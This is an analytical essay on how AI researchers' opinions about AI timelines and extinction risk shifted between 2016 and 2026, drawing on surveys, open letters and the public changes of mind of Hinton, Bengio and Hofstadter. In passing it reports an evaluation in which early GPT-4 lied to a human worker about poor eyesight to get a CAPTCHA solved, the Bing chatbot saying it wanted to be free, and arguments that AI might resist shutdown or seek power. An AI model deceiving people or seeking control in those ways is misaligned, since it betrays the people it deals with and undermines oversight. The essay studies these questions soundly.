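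A change in the mix of respondents could also hide a change of opinion, or look like one. In 2016, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. If either region's share of respondents changes between surveys, the combined date can move even when opinions within each region stay the same.

Asking the same people twice avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues did this with 49 of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it gives no support to the idea that researchers expected HLMI sooner by 2019. AI Impacts set up another panel in 2022 by contacting everyone who had completed either earlier survey and asking them the same questions again. This was the right way to find out whether GPT-3 and its successors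 had changed people's minds. AI Impacts' main report on the survey, last updated in May 2023, describes the panel but gives no results from it.

### From doubt to acceptance?

Most researchers neither rejected the case for danger in 2016 nor endorsed it in 2022, so there was no move from doubt to acceptance. Their answers on Russell's argument show this best. In both years AI Impacts showed people his comment about "spooky emergent consciousness", which covers both wrong goals and instrumental incentives.

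| View of the problem Russell describes | 2016 (%) | 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not real, or not important | 30 | 18 |
| At least moderately important | 70 | 82 |
| Among the most important in the field | 5 | 21 |
| Harder than other problems in AI | 33 | 57 |
| Less valuable to work on now than other problems | 63 | 40 |
| More valuable to work on now than other problems | 8 | 27 |

A large majority already thought in 2016 that Russell had identified an important problem, despite what Ng and LeCun were saying in public. The biggest change was in how important they considered it. The share who ranked it among the field's most important problems quadrupled, and far more people thought it worth working on immediately. Ng's view that the danger was not yet worth working on had become considerably less common, but it was still more common than the opposite view, by 40 percent to 27.

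These answers are also the surveys' closest measure of belief in the agency claim, but an imperfect one, because Russell's passage makes two points. Someone who had seen systems exploit badly chosen rewards, as many of Gates's interviewees had, could call the problem important for that reason alone while doubting that any machine would resist being switched off.

The surveys show no shift in when researchers expected HLMI. Most NLP researchers saw recent models as a step towards AGI, but there is no earlier survey to show whether this view had become more common. The typical researcher's answer about danger was also unchanged, though the share who thought disaster at least as likely as not had tripled to about one in eleven. Fewer researchers dismissed the subject in 2022, and most still expected advanced AI to do more good than harm.

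## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public changes of mind, November 2022 to the end of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. The company had further trained a successor of GPT-3 on conversations and human ratings, a method it had described that March. Little of this was new to specialists, and LeCun told reporters in January 2023 that the techniques were not particularly innovative.

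Few people outside the field had read the papers of 2022, and most researchers could not try the models in them. Google had not released PaLM or Minerva, so readers had only the examples and scores it published. Anyone could use GPT-3, but getting a good answer often took a carefully built prompt. ChatGPT responded to ordinary questions, so people could test it on their own work. According to the New Statesman, it gained 100 million users within two months, an internet record. The magazine also said that such models had improved far faster than experts expected. That was true of the forecasts for MATH, but not of the milestones that researchers had predicted in 2016.

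In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In a long conversation, it told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him, that he should leave his wife, and that it wanted to be free and alive. Roose had invited such answers by asking about its hidden, darker self, much as Lemoine had with LaMDA, so the episode is weak evidence that the chatbot wanted anything. In the dispute about safeguards, it supports Russell's doubts about what engineers can foresee, because the chatbot's behaviour surprised Microsoft. The company then limited conversations to five exchanges, and the outbursts became much rarer, which is how LeCun expected engineers to deal with faults.

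The Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI announced on 14 March. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor scored in about the bottom tenth. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later argued that many people in the comparison group had already failed the exam once, and that GPT-4's true rank was considerably lower. The improvement was still large, but OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, so outsiders could not tell how much of it came from scaling.

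OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources, which they could not. In one exercise, the model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. This shows that a model could deceive someone in the course of a task without being told to lie. It is not evidence that GPT-4 had goals of its own, because the testers had set the task and helped with some of the steps.

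### Hinton

Hinton's departure from Google, which the *New York Times* reported on 1 May 2023, did more than any other event to make the danger a respectable subject. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly" (quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, 2023).

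He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He said he now thought the machines were very close to human intelligence and would go well beyond it. He had expected this to take 30 to 50 years or longer.

One reason was what language models could do. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman (2023) describes Hinton growing more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. Hinton asked it to explain a joke he had written in reply to an interview request, "Fox News is an oxy moron". After he pointed out the space before "moron", ChatGPT suggested that the joke compared the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin. Like Branwen, Hinton thought that predicting the next word very well requires understanding, so he rejected the claim that such a system is only autocomplete.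 ChatGPT's explanation adds little to that argument, since PaLM had already explained jokes.

His other reason was more original and concerned hardware. Engineers build digital computers so that a program gives the same result on any machine of the right type, and they spend a great deal of energy to get that uniformity. An analog device can do the central calculation of a neural network far more cheaply. If each input is a voltage V and each weight is a conductance G (how easily a component lets current through), the current through each component is the product of the two, and the currents add up where the wires meet:

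I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

The drawback is that no two analog devices behave identically. Back-propagation needs an accurate model of the calculation to work out how each weight affects the loss, and nobody has such a model for a device with unknown quirks. In December 2022 Hinton published *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, which proposed a way around this. Each layer receives real and fake examples, and adjusts its own weights to be more active for the real ones. Since each layer learns from its own activity, training can continue even if something unknown happens to the signal between layers.

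The resulting weights suit only the machine that learned them. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes Hinton's conclusion that such a computation is mortal because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in that the same weights can run on another machine. Kleiner points out that "mortal" could mean either that nobody outside knows the device's quirks or that the device does something no conventional computer does. Hinton's later argument needs only the first, weaker meaning, because weights fitted to unknown quirks cannot be moved to another machine.

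A brain is mortal in this sense. When Hinton teaches someone quantum mechanics, he cannot copy his connections into the student's head, and the student has to learn slowly from what he says. If k digital copies of a network study different data, each can calculate a change to the same weights, and all of them can then apply the average:

w ← w − (η/k) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)

Here g₁ is the gradient that the first copy calculates from its own data, and η is the step size, as before. Every copy learns from the data of all the others. This works only because each weight has the same function in every copy.

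GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so at 16 bits each, a full set of changes contains 2.8 trillion bits. At Branwen's figure of 0.7 bits per character, a 100-character sentence conveys about 70 bits, so one exchange between copies contains roughly as many bits as 40 billion sentences. Much of what the copies exchange is redundant or noise, so this calculation overstates the difference in useful information, but the difference is still enormous.

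In the December paper, Hinton had presented mortality as a drawback worth accepting for a network of a trillion weights that ran on a few watts. By the following spring he had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. In the abstract of a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, published as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he concluded that digital computation was probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston also used his distinction, but suggested in *Mortal Computation* (2023) that AGI might require the mortal kind of computation, partly because they thought intelligence was closely connected to an organism's need to maintain itself.

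Hinton's argument gives a good reason to expect machines to know more than any person. But laboratories had for years trained networks by averaging changes across copies, so he was reinterpreting a familiar fact. He also told an audience in May that whenever one model learns something, "all the others know it". This is true of copies in training together, but the copies of GPT-4 that people were using had fixed weights and did not learn from one another's conversations. A set of weights is also immortal in a different way from a living thing, because a file can survive forever without doing anything to preserve itself, and people can delete it.

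Fast learning alone does not make a machine dangerous. To argue that such machines would be dangerous, Hinton relied on Russell's argument about instrumental incentives and offered no new evidence for it. He agreed with LeCun that machines lack the built-in drives of animals, but he expected someone to let them set their own subgoals, one of which would be gaining control. He added that they could learn how to manipulate people from everything written on the subject.

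Hinton called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in an interview with The New Yorker, but he already believed in the danger in 2015. That year he told Raffi Khatchadourian of the same magazine that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He did not expect human-level AI before 2070, though, and his later change of mind was about how soon the danger would come.

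Hinton's change of mind also began at least partly before 2023. The distinction between mortal and immortal computation was in print by the end of 2022, and its origin was much older. Scanlan's annotated version of Rothman's profile reproduces a story from Hinton's student days at Cambridge, when the philosopher Bernard Williams remarked that different thoughts must be different physical arrangements in the brain, whereas a computer's software is independent of its hardware. That autumn, according to the University of Toronto, Hinton also named PaLM, which dated from April 2022, alongside ChatGPT when he explained his alarm. His account of a sudden switch probably describes when he put these pieces together.

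### Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, who runs the Mila institute in Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep learning. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. On 5 April he wrote that there had been "an unexpected acceleration" and that his opinion had changed: "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" (quoted in Matuschak, 2023, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*). In July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could come within a few years or decades.

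Bengio's change of mind is easier to date than Hinton's, because he described it within weeks and said what he had believed a year earlier. He had known the argument for danger since at least 2019, when he followed the Facebook debate and asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point. His view changed when, like Hinton, he came to believe there was less time than he had thought.

Bengio then set out his reasoning more fully than Hinton did. *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, his essay of May 2023, starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle do what they do. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it would also communicate faster and have a larger memory. Someone could then deliberately give such a system a harmful goal, or give it a harmless one that led it to seek power. The argument holds even if most such systems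 are safe, because if many people can build them, one reckless or malicious person is enough to produce a dangerous one.

Bengio also proposed separating capability from agency by building AI that would develop theories of the world and answer questions, but would have no goals and take no actions. If this could be done, people could get much of the benefit of a very capable system without the problem Carlsmith described. The difficulty is commercial as well as technical. Customers who want work done will prefer a system that does it, and someone can turn a good question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next.

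### Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a celebrated book about minds and machines, had long been sceptical of AI built from large amounts of data. In June 2022 he wrote in the *Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. It also gave a world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it was unaware of its own ignorance.

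Within a week, a LessWrong post called *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* showed that GPT-3 could identify such questions as nonsense when the prompt said it could do so. Without that instruction, the most likely continuation of a question is an answer. Hofstadter had found a real weakness, because a reliable model should object to nonsense without being told that it can, but he had not shown that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense.

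A year later he sounded like a different man. In an interview published at the end of June 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that humanity might soon be eclipsed. Matuschak quotes him as saying "I think it's terrifying" and that he thought about it practically all the time. Part of his reason was theoretical. He had argued for decades that a mind depends on loops in which a system's activity feeds back on itself, and in a language model signals pass through the layers in one direction only. If such a network could think, his theory of what thinking requires was in trouble. Chalmers had included the lack of such loops among his reasons to doubt that language models were conscious. (A model does read its own earlier words when it writes the next one, so there is a loop of a kind, though not inside the network.)

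The quality of the writing had not won Hofstadter over. In July he published an article in the *Atlantic* about a passage GPT-4 had written in his voice on why he wrote his book. He found the passage hollow and quite unlike him.

Hofstadter's fear was not new. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former student, opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the company's engineers that he was terrified. He was afraid that creativity and emotional depth would turn out to be easy to mechanise, and that people would become relics. His alarm in 2023 was largely this same fear, which he now expected to come true sooner, and was only partly about machines doing harm. People who list him with Hinton and Bengio as a convert to AI risk miss this difference. Matuschak's list also includes Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center,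 who had worked on the problem for years and had not changed sides.

### The people who did not move

LeCun remained the best-known critic of the alarm. He had set out his alternative to language models in 2022, and in March 2023 he added a mathematical argument that they could never become reliable. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover once it does. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

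P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 percent, 37 percent of 100-token answers will be correct, but fewer than 1 percent of 500-token answers.

The formula is right, and it explains why a long chain of unchecked steps is fragile, but it relies on the weak assumption that errors are independent and permanent. A model can correct a mistake it detects, and most answers can be finished correctly in many ways. Minerva had also raised its scores by comparing 64 attempts. GPT-4 often wrote several hundred tokens of sound prose or code, so either its error rate was tiny or it could recover from mistakes.

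LeCun's conclusion about danger rested only partly on this argument. He accepted that machines would one day be more intelligent than people, but wrote in May 2023 that nobody yet had a basic design for AI at the level of a dog, so discussing how to make superhuman AI safe was premature. In his view, once such a design existed, engineers could give it objectives that included guardrails, and would not build it if they couldn't make it safe. The strongest point in his favour is that safety usually comes from work on real machines. But his case relies on the hope that people will recognise the decisive design before it is dangerous and that competing companies will then hold back.

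Mitchell questioned what the test scores meant. A person who passes a bar exam can usually do many other things that the exam doesn't test, but a model that has read thousands of exam questions may not be able to. In November 2023 she and two colleagues reported on visual puzzles that require inferring a simple rule, such as "move the object to the top", from a few examples. People solved 91 percent, and GPT-4, given a text version, solved 33 percent. This was better evidence than Hofstadter's bridge, because the researchers tested one concept at a time and gave the model fuller instructions after earlier criticism. The study showed that GPT-4 generalised less well than its exam results suggested, but not how long that would remain true.

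Mitchell also doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still pursue a goal in a way that any sensible person would see was mad, because she thought intelligence could not be separated so neatly from common sense and values. Carlsmith's reply to a similar objection was that a system might understand what people wanted and still not care. It is an open question whether a system trained on human writing is likely to be like this, and neither the boat race nor CoinRun settles it. In June, Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research posed an existential threat. About two thirds of the audience thought it did before the debate, and slightly fewer thought so afterward.

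Gebru had lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over *Stochastic Parrots* (she said the company had fired her, and it said she had resigned). When CNN asked Hinton about such critics in May 2023, he said their concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Bender and Gebru objected to this emphasis because, they held, talk of a machine's intentions hides the decisions of the company that built it. If a chatbot defames someone, the useful questions are who released it, what data they used and who will pay. Their argument is strongest on accountability, which does not depend on whether the model understands anything. It is weaker as a reason to ignore future danger, because a government can hold companies responsible for both present and future harms.

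Ng's views had shifted on AI's capabilities but not on the risk of extinction. In June, after meeting Hinton, he reported that they both thought language models understood the world to some extent, a view that half of NLP researchers had rejected for text-only models a year earlier. He still could not find a convincing account of how AI would kill everyone. In December he described giving GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war and failing to trick the model into using it. The experiment was sensible but small. It tested whether one model would follow one kind of bad instruction, while the argument for danger is mainly about systems that nobody instructs to do harm.

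### The two open letters

The Future of Life Institute published the letter that Bengio signed, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in late March 2023. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no leading laboratory stopped. Russell, Marcus, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives the early number of signatories as about 1,400, and Brown reported more than 27,000 by late May.

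Hinton did not sign. He didn't want to criticise companies publicly while he worked for one. He also thought that a halt might be rational but that it was naive to expect one, because companies and countries were competing.

The signatures are weak evidence of how many people feared extinction, because the letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as minds that might replace humanity. Marcus still thought language models were unreliable and far from AGI, but he worried about what people would do with them. A person could therefore want the pause while rejecting all three claims about capable, independent and dangerous machines.

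Bender, Gebru and their two co-authors objected within days, although the letter cited their paper, *Stochastic Parrots*. They accused the letter's writers of feeding the hype about powerful digital minds and ignoring the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and label synthetic text and images. These demands were more specific than most of the letter's proposals and did not conflict with a pause.

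Ng and LeCun opposed the proposed moratorium in a joint online discussion in April. Ng thought it would be unworkable without governments, and that having governments stop a technology they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. LeCun objected to slowing research, which he distinguished from regulating products. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too modest. In *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced by military action if necessary. Several current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public, called in a milder letter for cooperation on both the promise and the risks of AI.

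On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

This statement is much better evidence of opinion than the pause letter, because nobody could sign it without taking the possibility of extinction seriously. It still left out how likely extinction was, when it might happen and whether a machine or its users would be to blame. The signatories also didn't agree on any policy, which helps explain how people who wanted to stop building such systems could sign alongside people who were building them.

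LeCun and Ng both rejected the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. In October Ng suggested that some large companies were promoting fear of extinction because strict rules would hurt competitors who gave their models away. Hinton replied that his leaving Google to speak freely did not fit that theory. A company can profit from a warning, so its chief executive's signature is weak evidence that the warning is true. But the motive Ng described could not explain the warnings from Hinton or Bengio, and sceptics who worked for AI companies had interests of their own.

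### The survey of October 2023

People generally sign letters only if they agree with them, but AI Impacts also repeated its survey of researchers that October. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15 percent. AI Impacts contacted everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, up from two venues in the 2022 survey. In the comparisons it checked, researchers from the original two venues answered much like the rest.

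| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 10% chance of existing | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do all occupations | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean probability | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
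| Extinction or similar disempowerment from advances in AI, mean probability | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Respondents ranking Russell's problem among the field's most important | 21% | 13% |

(AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and small changes to its code later moved it to 2060.)

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after hardly moving in the previous six. The shift is too large to be an effect of question wording. Respondents who gave years put HLMI 17 years away and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, but even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 2022.

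It is harder to say what researchers had learned. For the 32 narrower milestones in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. In 2019 the milestone forecasts had moved while the HLMI forecast had not, so this is another sign that researchers do not derive one from the other. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have changed researchers' general sense of how far off HLMI was more than their forecasts for particular tasks.

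Respondents' concern did not rise as their forecast dates moved closer. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome returned to its 2016 level of 9 percent, so the 2022 increase looks less like the start of a trend. The share who ranked Russell's problem among the most important also fell, though it stayed well above the 2016 figure of 5 percent. But the mean answers to questions that mentioned only extinction and similar disempowerment barely changed, so the survey doesn't clearly show a fall in concern either.

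Grace and colleagues also asked which of 11 traits at least some leading AI systems would have by 2043. Eighty-two percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. Researchers therefore still found the agency claim the hardest to accept, at least in the form that worried Carlsmith.

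They worried more about people misusing AI. Eighty-six percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 percent said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The field was also divided over slowing AI progress, the idea behind the pause letter. Thirty-five percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 38 percent said faster progress would, and 27 percent chose the current pace.

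### The critics of the survey

Newspapers reported in January 2024 that surveyed researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explained why he had declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that assessed each risk and benefit properly.

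Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam had taken part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. He thought this vagueness drew attention away from urgent present problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who also co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' funders belonged to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophe.

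Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation, as in earlier years, did not mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions on extinction. Half of the respondents saw a list of more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. As for the funders, she said that money for such work was easy to find, and that the team spent much of it on paying respondents to reduce bias.

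Her best evidence was that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have produced that figure by answering in greater numbers. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, also reports that most groups responded at similar rates. Women, however, took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

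But the same evidence also supports Dietterich's view, because if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much knowledge. Ezra Karger and colleagues had found that college graduates gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times smaller after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace thought it unlikely that AI researchers were making such a large error, since someone who meant a tiny number would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5.

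She did not claim that the forecasts were reliable. She argued that people had often said nobody who works in AI fears extinction, and thousands of answers showed otherwise. That is enough to justify asking the question, even if the 5 percent is inaccurate. She also conceded that respondents might have had in mind disasters less complete than extinction, so part of van Erven's complaint remains valid.

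### Reanalysing the dates

Most people quoted only the forecast of 2047, which came from a question about tasks. On an almost identical question about occupations, respondents had given 2116. Tom Adamczewski found seven papers that reported either figure, and six of them gave only the one for tasks. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), he treated the questions as two wordings of one and combined the answers with equal weight.

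Adamczewski also took the median of everyone's probabilities for each year, whereas Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. A few people who are sure of an early date raise the mean in the early years, and a few who think it will take centuries lower it in the later ones. Using the median makes the combined curve start later and rise faster.

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
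|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 for occupations where the published paper has 2116.)

He was moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, but had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean. He also replaced the curves the original team had fitted to each person's three answers. Some of those curves had fitted badly, but the change made almost no difference to the total.

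Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 answers, so the gap between his date of 2073 and the previous year's 2060 does not show that researchers had moved their forecasts later. Under the original method, the dates for tasks and for occupations had both moved much earlier. His work does undermine the habit of quoting 2047 as the field's expectation. He estimated that a quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 a chance of more than 60 percent, and another quarter gave it less than 1 percent.

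## Explanations for the shift, tested against the record

Few researchers wrote down their reasons at the time, so the causes of the shift in opinion are harder to establish than its size. Each of the five plausible explanations implies something different about who changed their minds and when.

| Explanation | Who should have moved | When they should have moved |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at new results | People who followed or used the new models, including those who already knew the arguments | Soon after GPT-3, PaLM, Minerva and ChatGPT |
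| First exposure to the arguments | People who had never met them | Whenever they met them, whatever the models could do |
| A lower social cost of speaking | People who already worried in private | After respected colleagues spoke, and more in public than in anonymous surveys |
| A change in who counts as a researcher | Nobody, because newcomers simply differ from veterans | Gradually, as the field grew |
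| Money, advocacy and company interest | People who took the grants, joined the community or worked for the companies | As the money and the campaigns arrived |

### Surprise at new results

The chance of a disaster by a given year is roughly the chance that HLMI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a disaster if it does. New results mainly affect estimates of the first factor. They can also affect the second, since earlier HLMI leaves less time for safety research, but Minerva's unexpected success at competition mathematics was little evidence about whether engineers could control its successors.

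Hinton and Bengio fit this explanation best. Both already knew the argument that AI could be dangerous, and both said that what changed was how soon they expected machines to match people.

The surveys only partly support this explanation. AI Impacts asked separately about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, yet the share of respondents who saw at least a 50 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI, rose from 3 to 9 percent. Over the following year, the date moved 13 years earlier, but respondents did not rate disaster as more likely. Surprise at ChatGPT is a good explanation for the earlier dates but a poor one for the increased fear in 2022, because respondents as a whole had not brought their dates forward by then.

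The same results could also persuade one person and not another, depending on how much weight each gave to recent trends. Teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a month before ChatGPT came out, had to explain their forecasts in writing, and Hadshar summarised their reasons with the tournament's organisers. One team said that a few of its members expected AGI within about a decade because of the impressive models of the past year or two. Their teammates argued that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years and had repeatedly overlooked the obstacles. The same team noted that Gato and other new models had surprised many observers, and that the date for "weak AGI" on Metaculus had moved six years closer that year.

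### First exposure to the arguments

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in April 2023 that AI researchers often didn't know the arguments for extinction risk. If he was right, some of them might have changed their minds just by hearing those arguments.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to rate their familiarity with eight terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

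| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it (%) |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33 |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) | 58 |
| Instrumental convergence (the usual name for the argument about instrumental incentives) | 63 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77 |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0 |
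| Logistic regression | 2 |
| Markov random fields | 41 |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43 |

In Field's survey, 21 percent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and the table shows that 63 percent had little or no knowledge of it. The abstract wrongly gives the 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.

Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Most people who train neural networks do this every day, yet 43 percent of these experts barely recognised the name. Similarly, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, though most of the sample did not know the usual term for why this would happen.

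People who knew the safety terms did worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey, and they would already have known the terms and shared the worry.

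Field then tested exposure directly by giving each participant one of four short readings at random and asking about their beliefs before and after. The readings were a piece by Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached the questions after the reading. One participant objected that if people could predict the future by extending a trend, he would have made a fortune on the stock market. Participants read for only five minutes, so the result does not rule out an effect from longer exposure.

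At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. One question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

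| Knowledge of the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate (%) | Lowered it (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

(One person who had heard nothing before is not in the table.)

Newcomers moved most and people who already knew the arguments hardly moved, as would be expected if exposure to them caused the shift. The ten self-described experts on the arguments appeared to move in the other direction, but this means little because only two of them changed their answer.

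The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median answer before it began was already in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers on a similar question in 2023. Only eight people in the sample were faculty or academic researchers. Everyone answered the second survey straight after hearing one side's advocate, who was also an author of the study, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. If exposure reliably makes people more worried, those who had read a great deal should have arrived more worried than those who had read a little, but Kestin and Soares found no significant difference. The effect of exposure may fade, or it may be hidden because people who come to such a talk without having read much are already unusually anxious.

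Exposure to the argument does not explain Bengio's change of mind. Krueger, who studied in Bengio's laboratory from 2013, recalls that when newspapers covered Bostrom's book, Bengio blamed the concern on people reading too much science fiction. The two then argued about it in a long email exchange with the rest of the laboratory. Bengio had therefore heard the case from someone who believed it about eight years before he signed the pause letter. For less prominent researchers, the best evidence is still Gates's follow-up, in which half said that an interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs but did not say whether it had made them more worried.

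### Four months of argument

The 2022 tournament tested how well-informed people respond when they hear the arguments at length and have money at stake. It ran from June to October and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity, including AI. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on distant questions the organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers.

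| Median probability | Superforecasters (%) | AI experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1 | 9 |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5 | 46 |
| The same by 2100 | 75 | 87 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other.

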